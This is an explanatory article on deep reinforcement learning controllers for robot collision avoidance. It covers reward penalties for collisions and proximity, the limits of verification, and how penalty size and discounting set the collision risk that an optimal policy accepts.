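# Collision avoidance learned from reward penalties in robot navigation, and why it is hard to verify

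## What a learned local controller does

Robot navigation is the task of moving a robot to a target without hitting anything. Designers usually split the work between two programs. The global planner picks a route over a map. The local controller turns current sensor readings into the next motion command several times a second, so it has to handle whatever the map leaves out, such as a moved chair or a person in the corridor.

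For roughly ten years, researchers have trained local controllers by deep reinforcement learning. The controller is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. It steers a robot by trial and error, mostly in simulation, while a training program adjusts the weights so that actions with good consequences become more frequent. To teach avoidance, the researchers subtract points when the robot hits something or comes too close. These controllers often get through their tests with few collisions, but it is much harder to show that one will not collide in a situation nobody tested.

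### Planner and controller

The global planner receives a map, a starting point and a destination, and returns a path or a list of waypoints. The local controller, often called a "local planner", receives the next waypoint and the latest sensor readings, and returns a command such as a pair of wheel speeds. *ColorDynamic* (2025), which presents one such controller, describes its job as following the planner's path while avoiding new obstacles. Neither program works well alone. Global methods suit static surroundings but adapt poorly to change, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance and Local Path Replanning*. Local methods react in real time but have too little information to guarantee a good overall route.

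The handover between the planner and the controller can be very simple. In *PRM-RL* (Faust, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017), the planner returned a list of waypoints and the learned controller drove towards the first. Once the robot was within half a metre of it, the planner substituted the next. The controller never received the map. In this arrangement, the local controller makes the last decision before any collision. Even if the route is clear of every wall on the map, the robot will hit a chair in its way if the controller outputs the wrong command.

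### One step of the Turtlebot controller

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained controllers small enough to describe completely. Their robot was a Turtlebot 3, a cheap research platform about 14 by 18 centimetres across. They used seven beams from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. The beams were 30° apart, spanned the half circle in front of the robot and reached one metre. The task was "mapless" navigation, in which the robot is given the direction and distance of its target but no map of the arena.

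At each step the network receives nine numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1: seven lidar distances, the angle to the target and the distance to it. Each of the 16 units in the first hidden layer multiplies the nine numbers by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The 16 units of the second layer do the same with the outputs of the first. Three output units then each compute a final weighted sum, which is the score for FORWARD, LEFT or RIGHT. The robot takes the action with the highest score. FORWARD moves it 5 centimetres, and LEFT and RIGHT rotate it on the spot by 30°. The controller has 483 weights and constants in total.

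Suppose the beam 30° to the left of centre reads 0.3 metres, the other six read a clear metre, and RIGHT gets the highest score. The robot turns right, and each reading shifts one beam to the left. The obstacle now appears on the beam 60° to the left, and the beam on the far right measures a new distance. The change after FORWARD is harder to predict, because the new distances depend on the shape of the surroundings, which no input describes. Either action changes the next observation, so the controller, robot and surroundings form a closed loop.

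The nine numbers give the network an incomplete picture of its surroundings. At the full range of one metre, neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart, so a table leg can stand between them undetected. The network also has no memory, so identical readings always produce the same action, whether the object ahead is a wall or a person walking towards the robot. Other controllers have richer inputs. Faust and colleagues, for example, used 64 beams over 220° with a range of five metres, and their network output wheel speeds. The basic design is still a network that takes in numbers and outputs a command.

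### Reward, return and trial and error

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the nine numbers are the observation, and the policy is the function from observation to action, here the network with its weights at their current values. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to arrival, collision or a time limit. After every action the training program computes a reward. For the Turtlebot this was +1 on arrival and −1 on collision, with a small extra term for progress at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones discounted:

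$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Amir and colleagues set it to 0.99. At that value, an arrival 20 steps away, which is a metre of straight driving, adds about 0.82 to the return, and one 100 steps away adds about 0.37. The penalty for a distant collision shrinks in the same proportion. Training searches for weights that maximize the expected return, which is the average over starting positions, targets and chance. That average is the whole objective, so no part of it singles out a situation in which the robot must not move forward.

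Amir and colleagues trained controllers with three algorithms that use rewards to set the network's weights in different ways. Double DQN learns to estimate the return that follows each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce makes an action more probable when high rewards came with it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a policy alongside a second network that estimates returns, and limits how far each update can shift the policy. In all three, nobody labels the correct action for an observation. The team trained for up to 100,000 episodes in Unity3D, a game engine that can run a simulation more than ten times faster than real time, and kept only controllers that reached the target in at least 96% of episodes during training. The 780 remaining controllers had the same network layout but different weights, because the algorithm, the random seed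 or the length of training differed.

Simulation is almost unavoidable because collisions are part of the training data. In *Towards cognitive exploration through deep reinforcement learning for mobile robots*, Tai and Liu (2016) taught a simulated Turtlebot to wander through rooms using a depth camera. They ran it at 0.32 metres per second in training and 0.25 in testing, partly so that it would crash more often in training and provide more examples of collisions. Few laboratories would deliberately make a real robot crash more often. The drawback is that the controller learns from simulated sensors and simulated friction, and Zhang still lists the gap between simulation and reality among the field's open problems in 2026.

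### The dynamic window approach, for comparison

Classical local controllers avoid obstacles differently. The best-known example is the dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) set out in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*. At each step, the program lists the combinations of forward speed and turning speed that the motors can reach in the next moment. It discards every combination from which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle along the resulting path. A robot that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so at 95 centimetres per second, with braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 90 centimetres. The program scores the remaining combinations on progress towards the goal, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, and carries out the one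 with the highest score. Fox and colleagues ran their robot RHINO this way at up to 95 centimetres per second in populated surroundings.

Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, call the scheme "safe by construction" but point out that one can construct cases in which the robot never reaches its goal. The scheme is safe only if the sensors register the obstacle, the obstacle stays still while the robot brakes, and the brakes perform as the model assumes. An engineer can read the rule, list these conditions and examine them one at a time.

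The Turtlebot network generates no candidate motions, computes no stopping distance and has no equivalent of the discarding step. The reading of 0.3 metres is one of its nine inputs, and the robot turns away only if the weights give a turn a higher score than FORWARD for those nine numbers. With the target at a slightly different angle, FORWARD might score higher. Avoidance in such a controller is a tendency stored in its weights, and nobody can tell by reading the 483 numbers in which situations it will fail.

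Researchers have accepted this for practical reasons. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical methods depend on hand-made cost functions, manual tuning and reliable short-term prediction. A trained network moves much of that work into simulation. However, *Learning-Based Navigation for Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) reverses the usual arrangement. It uses a neural network as the global planner and bases the local controller on the dynamic window approach, even though it describes that approach as conservative in cluttered rooms.

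### How learned controllers came into use

*Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes CADRL, an early method for robots to avoid one another without exchanging messages. CADRL trains a network to estimate how quickly a robot will reach its goal, given its own position and velocity and those of its neighbour. To choose a motion, the program samples candidate velocities, projects both robots a short step ahead on the assumption that the neighbour holds its course, and picks the candidate with the best combination of immediate reward and estimated future reward. CADRL thus keeps part of the classical procedure, since it examines candidate motions and computes the separation for each by geometry. However, it only penalizes a candidate that leads to contact and does not rule it out. In the 2016 simulations,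 CADRL cut the time to goal by more than 26% compared with ORCA, a classical method for reciprocal avoidance. Shen and colleagues trace later work that dropped the lookahead and trained a network to output the action directly.

Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017), in *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to steer a single robot among fixed obstacles. The network took in ten range readings, the target's position and the robot's last velocity, and output forward and turning speeds. After about 20 hours of training in simulation, it controlled a real Turtlebot in an office without further training and reached every target without a collision. Move Base, a standard map-based navigation program, needed human help in the same office. That comparison favours the network somewhat, because the team restricted Move Base to the same ten readings and filled in the rest of its scan by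 interpolation. A second network of identical design, trained in a simulated room with more widely spaced obstacles, completed the simulated test course without a collision but failed to finish the task in the real world.

A mapless controller can also get stuck behind a wide barrier or in a dead end. PRM-RL addressed this by putting a roadmap planner above the controller. A roadmap planner scatters points over the free space of a floor plan and links neighbouring points, usually when the straight line between them is clear. Faust and colleagues instead had the learned controller attempt each link 20 times in simulation, with noisy sensors, and kept the link if at least 85% of the attempts succeeded. The planner then routed the robot only along the links that were kept.

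They say that the resulting paths "cannot guarantee to be collision-free". They multiplied the success rates of the links and expected 90 to 95% of routes to succeed on their four floor plans. In the 2017 simulations, 38 to 56% did, which was still well above the 8 to 28% for a roadmap with straight-line links. They attributed some of the failures to the robot still moving when the planner switched waypoints, which trials of separate links presumably did not reproduce. In *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019) reported more than 5.8 kilometres of driving on physical robots with an improved version.

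A classical planner above a learned controller remains one of the main patterns in Shen and colleagues' survey of work from 2015 to 2025. They also review networks that only tune a classical controller or predict where obstacles will move. For networks that output motion commands directly, they list limited safety guarantees among the weaknesses, along with limited generalization and interpretability.

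### Observed and verified avoidance

The collision-free drive through the office in 2017 is a case of observed avoidance. It is good evidence about the routes the robot drove and weaker evidence about similar ones, but it leaves many possible observations untested. Dividing each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs into just ten levels gives a billion combinations, and the real inputs vary continuously. Many of those combinations will never occur in any building, but nobody has a list of the ones that will.

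Verifying avoidance means proving it for every case in a stated set, under stated assumptions. For the Turtlebot, the set might be all observations in which the beam straight ahead reads less than 18.5 centimetres, the other beams show room to turn and the target is still some way off. The property to prove is that FORWARD never gets the highest score. A program called a verifier either proves this for the whole set or returns a counterexample, an observation of nine numbers for which the network outputs FORWARD. Amir and colleagues ran such checks on their 780 controllers, all of which had passed the 96% filter. More than 96% of the controllers failed at least one check.

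When a controller passes verification, the proof covers only its individual outputs for the readings it receives. It does not cover the path the robot follows over the next hundred steps, or obstacles the sensor misses, such as a table leg between two beams.

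## How collisions are written into the reward

All 780 Turtlebot controllers learned from the same reward formula. After each step, Amir and colleagues computed

$$r_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001$$

where $d_t$ is the robot's distance to its target after step *t*. The last step of an episode also brought the +1 for arrival or the −1 for collision. Nothing else in the formula refers to obstacles. Whatever avoidance the controllers acquired came from that −1 and from the fact that a collision ends the episode. Other researchers add terms for coming close to an obstacle or for heading towards a moving one.

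### Arrival, progress and time

The arrival bonus defines the task, and because future rewards are discounted, it also favours quick routes over slow ones. In principle, this bonus alone could teach the robot most of what it needs, but an untrained robot moves more or less at random and hardly ever reaches the target. Most episodes then bring no bonus, so the algorithm has little information for telling good actions from bad ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (Anas, Ong and Malik, 2023) reports this problem with a simulated Turtlebot 3 among moving obstacles, which struggled to learn a good policy from the arrival bonus alone.

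The progress term gives the algorithm feedback at every step. With distances in metres, a FORWARD step of 5 centimetres straight towards the target earns 0.15, the same step away from it loses 0.15, and a turn on the spot earns nothing. Without discounting, this adds up to 3 points for every metre the robot gets closer to the target, whatever route it takes. A robot that starts two metres away and reaches the target therefore collects about 6 points for progress and 1 for arriving, so progress makes up most of the return.

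The 0.001 deducted per step is a weak time penalty, meant to discourage dawdling. A robot that turned on the spot forever would lose only 0.1 in total, because the discount shrinks each later deduction.

Anas and colleagues needed a stronger time penalty because their progress terms did not penalise the robot for moving away from the target. The robot received +1 for any step that brought it closer and +1 for any step that improved its heading, so it could have collected points indefinitely by oscillating near the target. They subtracted 2 at every step, so that the best ordinary step scored exactly zero. They also gave the robot +200 for each intermediate waypoint, placed 0.6 metres ahead of it on the straight line to the target, and observed quicker learning and more efficient paths.

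### The collision penalty and what triggers it

The simplest collision penalty is a fixed deduction, the same for a graze and a full-speed impact. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this in research on self-driving cars, where a light bump and a fast collision with a pedestrian can cost the same. One alternative they review scales the penalty with speed:

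$$r = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

Here *x* is a constant and *v* is the vehicle's speed at impact. At a speed of 1 the penalty is 1.5*x*, and at a speed of 2 it is 4.5*x*. A speed-dependent penalty is of little use in the running example, because the robot always moves in steps of 5 centimetres.

The training program also needs a rule for deciding when a collision has happened. A simulator stores the position and shape of every object, so it can report actual contact. The other common rule is a threshold on range readings. Tai and colleagues, whose network drove a real Turtlebot through an office, counted a collision whenever the smallest reading fell below a set limit. This rule penalizes the robot whenever it detects an object within the limit, even if the robot hasn't touched it.

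*Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina, 2023) counts a collision when the robot comes within 0.3 metres of an obstacle in training, but within 0.2 metres in evaluation. Passing a wall at 0.25 metres would therefore count as a collision in training but not in evaluation. The stricter training rule builds in a margin, but it also means that readers need to know which threshold was used to interpret a collision rate.

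A threshold can also miss a collision if the program checks only a few beams and the obstacle stands between two of them. The algorithm then treats the contact as an ordinary step. Conversely, the robot can receive a penalty for an obstacle that its network cannot detect. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues gave their network only depth camera images but used a separate laser to identify collisions, so this can happen wherever the laser covers an angle that the camera does not.

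### Penalties before contact

If the only penalty is for collisions, a robot that clears a chair leg by a centimetre gets the same reward as one that clears it by a metre. The penalty also comes only on contact, which may be several steps after the action that made the collision unavoidable, so the algorithm needs many similar crashes to identify that action.

A proximity penalty applies earlier. Xie and Dames, in *DRL-VO*, trained a Turtlebot 2 to drive through simulated crowds with this rule, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres:

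$$r = \begin{cases} -20 & \text{if } d \le 0.3 \\ -0.2\,(1.2 - d) & \text{if } 0.3 < d \le 1.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At 0.7 metres the robot loses 0.1 per step, and just outside the contact distance it loses 0.18. If it moves a few millimetres closer, it loses 20. The graded penalty is therefore mild compared with the penalty for contact.

Designers draw this curve in different ways. *Accelerated Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses two flat bands. The robot incurs one fixed penalty when its distance to an obstacle is between one and two times a set minimum, and double that penalty below the minimum. Within a band the penalty is constant, so the algorithm gets no signal that the robot is moving closer until it crosses an edge. *DWA-RL* (Patel, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead subtracts 30/*d* for the obstacles anywhere in sensor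 range, so a single obstacle three metres away subtracts 10 points per step.

Designers can put information about danger into the observation instead of the reward. Anas and colleagues computed a collision probability for each moving obstacle from its distance and the time left before contact. They used it to choose which obstacle's position and velocity to feed to the network. Their reward has no proximity penalty, yet the robot reached its target in all ten runs in each of four kinds of simulated crowd. Versions without the full probability also reached the target but took longer, because they made wide detours around the obstacles.

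### Penalties that depend on motion

Distance is a poor measure of danger when obstacles move. A person one metre ahead poses little risk if they are walking away, but may reach the robot in under a second if they are walking towards it. Xie and Dames point out that people in dense crowds follow one another closely but leave more room for someone coming the other way.

The usual remedy in driving research is a penalty based on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. When this time falls below a critical value, the program subtracts either a fixed amount of reward or an amount that grows as the time shrinks. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining the growing penalty with a separate one for actual collisions.

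Xie and Dames instead reward the robot for pointing in a safe direction. At each training step, their program samples possible headings and discards any that would lead to contact if the robot and all nearby pedestrians kept their speed and course. Of the rest, it picks the one closest to the direction of the next waypoint. The robot then receives

$$r = 0.6\left(\tfrac{\pi}{6} - |\theta|\right)$$

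where θ is the angle between its current heading and the chosen one. It earns about 0.31 if it already points the right way, nothing at 30° off, and a negative amount beyond that. They trained a second policy without this term. In simulated crowds of 5 to 55 people, the policy with the term had a much higher success rate at every crowd size and a similar speed.

Patel and colleagues reward the robot for passing behind a moving obstacle and penalize it for being in front. When they removed the reward for passing behind but kept the penalty, the success rate fell from 100% to 64% in a scene where walls could hide the pedestrians, but only from 42% to 40% in their densest crowd. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the drop from 42% to 40% is a difference of one trial.

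Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stretch the penalised zone around each person in the direction of relative motion. If the person is approaching, the penalty is based on

$$R = A \exp\!\left(-c\left[\frac{x^2}{(v+1)^{1.8}} + (v+1)^{0.2}\,y^2\right]\right)$$

where *v* is the person's speed relative to the robot, *x* is the robot's distance from the person along the direction of that motion, and *y* is its distance to the side. *A* is a negative constant, and *c* sets how fast the penalty fades. For a robot and a person who are each half a metre in radius, the zone begins 0.2 metres before contact if neither moves relative to the other. If they close head-on at 1.5 metres per second, the formula puts the start at about 1.7 metres.

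They compared the new penalty with the distance-based penalty from CADRL, an early method for robots that avoid one another without communicating. They trained four network designs with each reward in scenes with five simulated people, then tested them on 500 cases per crowd size. With 20 people, the new penalty raised the success rate from 0.44 to 0.59 for one design and from 0.34 to 0.42 for another. It made almost no difference to CADRL itself (0.32 against 0.34) and lowered the fourth design's rate from 0.34 to 0.25. They suspect that the fourth design did worse because part of its network handles fixed obstacles, which the training scenes lacked. After extra training with fixed obstacles, it did slightly better with the new penalty than with CADRL's in crowds of up to 15 people, but still worse with 20.

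A velocity-based penalty is useful only if the network's input contains information about how the obstacles are moving. The simulator can always compute the penalty because it has every velocity. The network in the running example gets no information about motion, so identical readings could lead to different penalties, and it could learn only their average.

### Published designs side by side

In this table, *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres, and the other letters are constants that the designer sets. "Progress" means how much closer the robot gets to the target in one step.

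| Design | Arrival | Collision | What counts as a collision | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | +1 | −1 | hitting an obstacle in simulation | 3 × progress; −0.001 per step |
| Tai and colleagues | *a* | −*b* | smallest range reading below a limit | *k* × progress |
| Niu and colleagues | *a* | −2*b* | distance below a minimum *m* | −*b* between *m* and 2*m*; progress; deductions for very fast turns and slow driving |
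| Anas and colleagues | +200 | −200 | collision with an obstacle | −2 per step; +1 if closer; +1 if heading improves; +200 per waypoint |
| Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues, simple version | no target | −10 | laser reading of 0.3 m | +0.1 per step |
| Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues, second version | no target | −10 | laser reading of 0.3 m | forward speed minus turning speed, per step |
| Xie and Dames | +20 | −20 | 0.3 m or less | 3.2 × progress; −0.2(1.2 − *d*) within 1.2 m; heading term; deduction for fast turns; −20 if time runs out |
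| Patel and colleagues | +2000 | −2000 | less than 0.5 m | 2.5 × progress; −30/*d*; steering term |
| Maddumage and colleagues, distance | +1 | −0.25 | gap of zero | −0.1 + *d*/2 within 0.2 m |
| Maddumage and colleagues, velocity | +1 | −0.25 | gap of zero | 0 to −0.24, depending on relative velocity |

Only the proportions between the rewards in a design matter, and they affect how much risk of collision the best policy accepts. Multiplying every reward by 2000 leaves the best policy unchanged, so the penalty of Patel and colleagues is not 2000 times as severe as the Turtlebot's. The proportions vary widely, even among designs whose arrival reward and collision penalty are the same size. A collision cancels the reward for 33 centimetres of progress in the running example, 6.25 metres in the design of Xie and Dames, and 800 metres in that of Patel and colleagues.

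Two reward functions from Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues have the same collision penalty and show how much the reward for collision-free steps matters. Their robot had no target and only had to keep moving without hitting anything. The first function gives +0.1 for each collision-free step, so driving in small circles is rewarded as much as exploring the room. The second gives 0.4 for a fast straight step and penalizes turning, which makes circling a poor choice. The researchers tested both on a circuit between walls, partly to find out whether a policy had merely learned to drive in circles.

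### What the end of an episode is worth

Most training programs end the episode at a collision. The robot then loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards, and this loss can exceed the collision penalty in the reward formula.

In the simple version above, a robot that survives all 400 steps of an episode collects 0.1 at each step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues used, these rewards are worth about 9.8 at the start. A robot that collides immediately loses that 9.8 as well as the 10 points in the formula, so it would have a reason to avoid obstacles even without the explicit penalty. The same holds for the Turtlebot. One metre from its target with a clear path, it can expect a further return of about 3.5, mostly for progress. A collision there therefore lowers its return by about 4.5, and the −1 penalty accounts for less than a quarter of that.

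If future rewards are negative, ending the episode early avoids them. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues also trained robots to reach a target, and in one version of their reward every step earned between −0.8 and 0, with 0 only for driving straight towards the target at full speed. A robot that circles without finding the target averages about −0.4 per step. Over a 350-step episode, this adds up to roughly −39 after discounting, compared with −10 for an immediate crash, so crashing is by far the better option for a robot that cannot yet find its target. They also tried a positive version of the same reward, without the constant deduction.

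Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem for a car behind a stationary obstacle. If every step of waiting is penalised, the total can exceed the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle then becomes the best available action. Large proximity penalties can have the same effect. Under the 30/*d* rule, 200 steps at three metres from an obstacle add up to the same penalty as a collision, before discounting. Waiting cannot make a collision worthwhile for the Turtlebot, because its time penalties never total more than 0.1. Xie and Dames give the same 20-point penalty for running out of time as for a collision, so their robot cannot avoid the penalty by standing still until the episode ends.

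### Training past the first collision

Ending an episode after a collision also moves the robot to a new starting position, so if it crashes in a narrow gap, it gets no second attempt there. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tests an alternative that gives each episode a collision budget. The robot incurs the penalty at every collision but continues from where it is, with the same obstacles and target, until it has used up the budget.

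Their reward was +10 for arrival, −10 for collision and a progress term otherwise. The algorithm trains a network to estimate the return from each action, and for an ordinary step it adjusts that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \times (\text{estimated return from the next observation}).$$

For a collision, Wang and colleagues dropped the second part, so the estimate moved towards −10 alone. They also excluded the first step after a collision from the training data if that step was collision-free. Otherwise, rewards from after the crash could have affected the estimates and made crashing look less bad. The calculation therefore treated every collision as the end of the episode, even though the simulated robot drove on.

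Each version was trained for 50,000 steps with ten random seeds and tested on 50 tasks, with any collision counted as a failure. With a budget of two collisions, the success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in a new one. The gain in learning speed was larger, with the two-collision version reaching success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps than the standard method.

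Larger budgets did worse, and with a budget of 50 the success rate stayed below the standard method's throughout training. This is probably because a stuck robot hits the same obstacle repeatedly and fills the training data with near-identical crashes. When Wang and colleagues discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had barely changed, budget size mattered much less. In the unfamiliar environment, the spread in final success rates across budgets fell from 9.4 percentage points to between 1.8 and 4.6, depending on the heading threshold.

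They also drove three physical robots through four cluttered scenes. The robots trained with a budget of two completed the scenes, while those trained in the standard way got stuck or collided. These were demonstrations rather than repeated trials, so most of the evidence comes from the simulations. The simulations indicate that some failures in narrow passages come from too little practice there, and a larger penalty would not provide more.

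### Which added terms leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who adds a progress term or a proximity penalty usually wants to speed up learning, and may also change which policy is best without intending to. Ng, Harada and Russell settled in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which additions are harmless in every case. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s* of the robot and its surroundings. A step from state *s* to state *s′* then earns the extra reward

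$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. That amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts equally and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added term without this form changes the best policy in some task.

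The Turtlebot's progress term almost fits the formula. With a potential of −3 times the distance to the target, the formula gives $3(d_{t-1} - 0.99\,d_t)$, which differs from the actual term by only 0.03 for each metre of remaining distance. Collisions cause a larger discrepancy. A crash ends the episode away from the target, where the potential is not zero, and the robot keeps the reward for the distance it has covered. A robot that drives one metre closer and then crashes finishes with a return of nearly +2, while one that only turns on the spot finishes slightly below zero. With just the arrival bonus and the collision penalty, crashing would have scored lower than turning on the spot. The progress term can therefore reverse the order of two policies as well as guide the search.

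Ordinary proximity penalties are further from the required form, because the robot loses reward at every step near an obstacle and regains none when it leaves. Under Xie and Dames's rule, ten steps at 0.7 metres lose the robot one point. A potential-based version would use −0.2(1.2 − *d*) as the potential within 1.2 metres. The robot would then lose about 0.1 on the way in and regain about 0.1 on the way out, so the proximity term would total almost the same for a route past the obstacle as for a detour around it.

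Such a version might help the robot learn sooner, but it would not make the final policy keep the robot farther from people and obstacles. Designers generally want that distance because sensors are noisy and people dislike robots that brush past them, so the penalty has to change the best policy. The size of the penalty is then part of the task definition, and designers cannot use the theorem to choose it.

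## How the size of the penalty sets the accepted risk

A collision penalty subtracts from a robot's reward when it collides. Training optimizes for the highest expected return, so the best policy takes a risky route whenever the route's average gain exceeds its expected collision penalty. This is true of any finite penalty, but a larger one lowers the collision risk at which the route stops being worthwhile. A designer can calculate that risk from the reward formula before training.

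### The break-even risk for the Turtlebot

Suppose the Turtlebot starts one metre from its target but has to drive around furniture, so the trip takes 200 steps. If we ignore discounting for now, the robot earns 3 points for closing the distance and 1 for arriving, and loses 0.2 in time penalties, for a return of 3.8. If it crashes after 100 steps with half the distance closed, it earns 1.5 points for progress and loses 0.1 for time and 1 for the collision, for a return of 0.4. If it spends all 200 steps turning on the spot, its return is −0.2.

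Crashing therefore scores higher than staying put under this reward. Almost any owner of the furniture would prefer that the robot stay put, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.6 for the reward to match that preference.

Now add a narrow gap that saves 50 steps. Getting through it gains the robot 0.05 in time penalties. Crashing halfway loses it about 3.4, the difference between 3.8 and 0.4. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a collision probability of

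$$p = \frac{0.05}{3.4} \approx 1.5\%.$$

If one attempt in a hundred ends in a crash, the policy with the highest expected return under this reward still goes through the gap every time, so better training would not make the robot avoid it.

Only 1 of the 3.4 points comes from the collision penalty, and the other 2.4 are return that the robot forgoes because the episode ends. With a penalty of *C*, the break-even risk is 0.05/(*C* + 2.4):

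| Collision penalty | Total loss from a crash | Break-even risk for saving 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 12.4 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 102.4 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1,002.4 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 50,002.4 | 0.0001% |

Removing the penalty would raise the accepted risk only from 1.5% to 2.1%. Lowering the risk to one in a million would take a penalty about 50,000 times the reward for arriving. In the published navigation rewards described so far that include both numbers, the collision penalty is never larger than the arrival reward.

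Some designs make the trade-off between collisions and detours explicit. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a paper on the clearance a simulated robot arm keeps, subtracts 0.05 for every step and a further 0.2 for every step inside an obstacle. Leaving aside the other reward terms, the added penalty for one step inside an obstacle equals the penalty for four steps of detour.

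### What discounting does to the price

At the Turtlebot's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 20 steps ahead counts for 82% of its nominal size. At 0.96, it would count for only 44%. Discounting therefore reduces the crash penalty relative to the benefits of a risky move whenever those benefits come before the crash.

Discounting also makes shortcuts more attractive, because the robot collects its progress reward and arrival bonus sooner. For the gap, this matters more than the shrinking penalty. If the robot closes the distance evenly along either route, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the 200-step route is worth 1.35 at the start, a successful trip through the gap 1.70, and a crash halfway through the gap 0.53. Compared with taking the 200-step route, the robot gains about 0.36 if it gets through the gap and loses about 0.82 if it crashes. It therefore breaks even at a collision risk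 of roughly 30%, up from 1.5% without discounting. Lowering the break-even risk to one in a million with discounting would take a penalty of nearly 750,000.

These figures depend on the made-up geometry of the gap. But designers commonly choose a discount factor because it makes training work, and in this example that choice multiplies the accepted risk by twenty.

### Driving rewards compared with a parked car

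Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this kind of calculation for published research on self-driving cars. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily picked ten of these for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and step length, so they got the missing details by writing to the researchers. They could then compute returns for nine of the ten.

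Knox and colleagues first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The crash has the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions. They did not calculate returns for the remaining papers, but after reading the reward functions in those papers, they expected a similar proportion to give the crash the higher return. The Turtlebot's reward does too, with 0.4 for the crash and −0.2 for staying still.

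The two reward functions that passed could still tolerate a great many crashes. To find out how many, they looked for the indifference point, the probability *p* of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If the Turtlebot's collision penalty were 10, a crash halfway through a trip would score −8.6. The share of trips *p* that the robot must complete to match the average score of one that never sets off is given by −0.2 = 3.8*p* − 8.6(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.68. The robot can therefore crash on almost a third of its trips and still do as well as if it had stayed put. At that rate it completes 2.1 trips for every crash and, counting the half trip that ends in the crash, covers 2.6 trip lengths per collision. Knox and colleagues converted their results to kilometres per collision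 in the same way.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used estimates of how often American drivers crash, including a rough one for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that of the drunk teenagers. One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world standards. The human figures are also imprecise, because they count only collisions reported to the police and multiply the teenagers' rate by 37 to account for alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a lot of error.

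All these returns are undiscounted. Nearly all of the papers discounted rewards in training, but Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to learning, not as part of the task. Discounting would usually make the crash look even better, because the penalty comes after the progress and is therefore discounted more.

They also found that all eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. That procedure can produce a car that drives acceptably in the test scenes, but it doesn't require anyone to ask how many crashes per kilometre would be acceptable under the reward. Navigation research seems to have changed little since 2021. In the May 2026 experiments on collision budgets, the collision penalty was still no higher than the arrival reward.

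### Heavy penalties and robots that stop moving

Knox and colleagues discuss the usual objection to reducing the risk with a much larger penalty, which is that it teaches an untrained robot not to move. The robot crashes on most trips, so at its present skill it earns more reward by staying put. Once it learns to do that, it stops gathering the experience it needs to improve.

A Turtlebot that crashes halfway through 90% of its trips gets a higher return from turning on the spot than from driving once the penalty exceeds about 2. The threshold is 5.6 if it crashes on half of its trips and nearly 400 if it crashes on 1%. With a penalty of 50,000, driving gives the higher return only if the robot crashes on fewer than about one in 12,500 trips.

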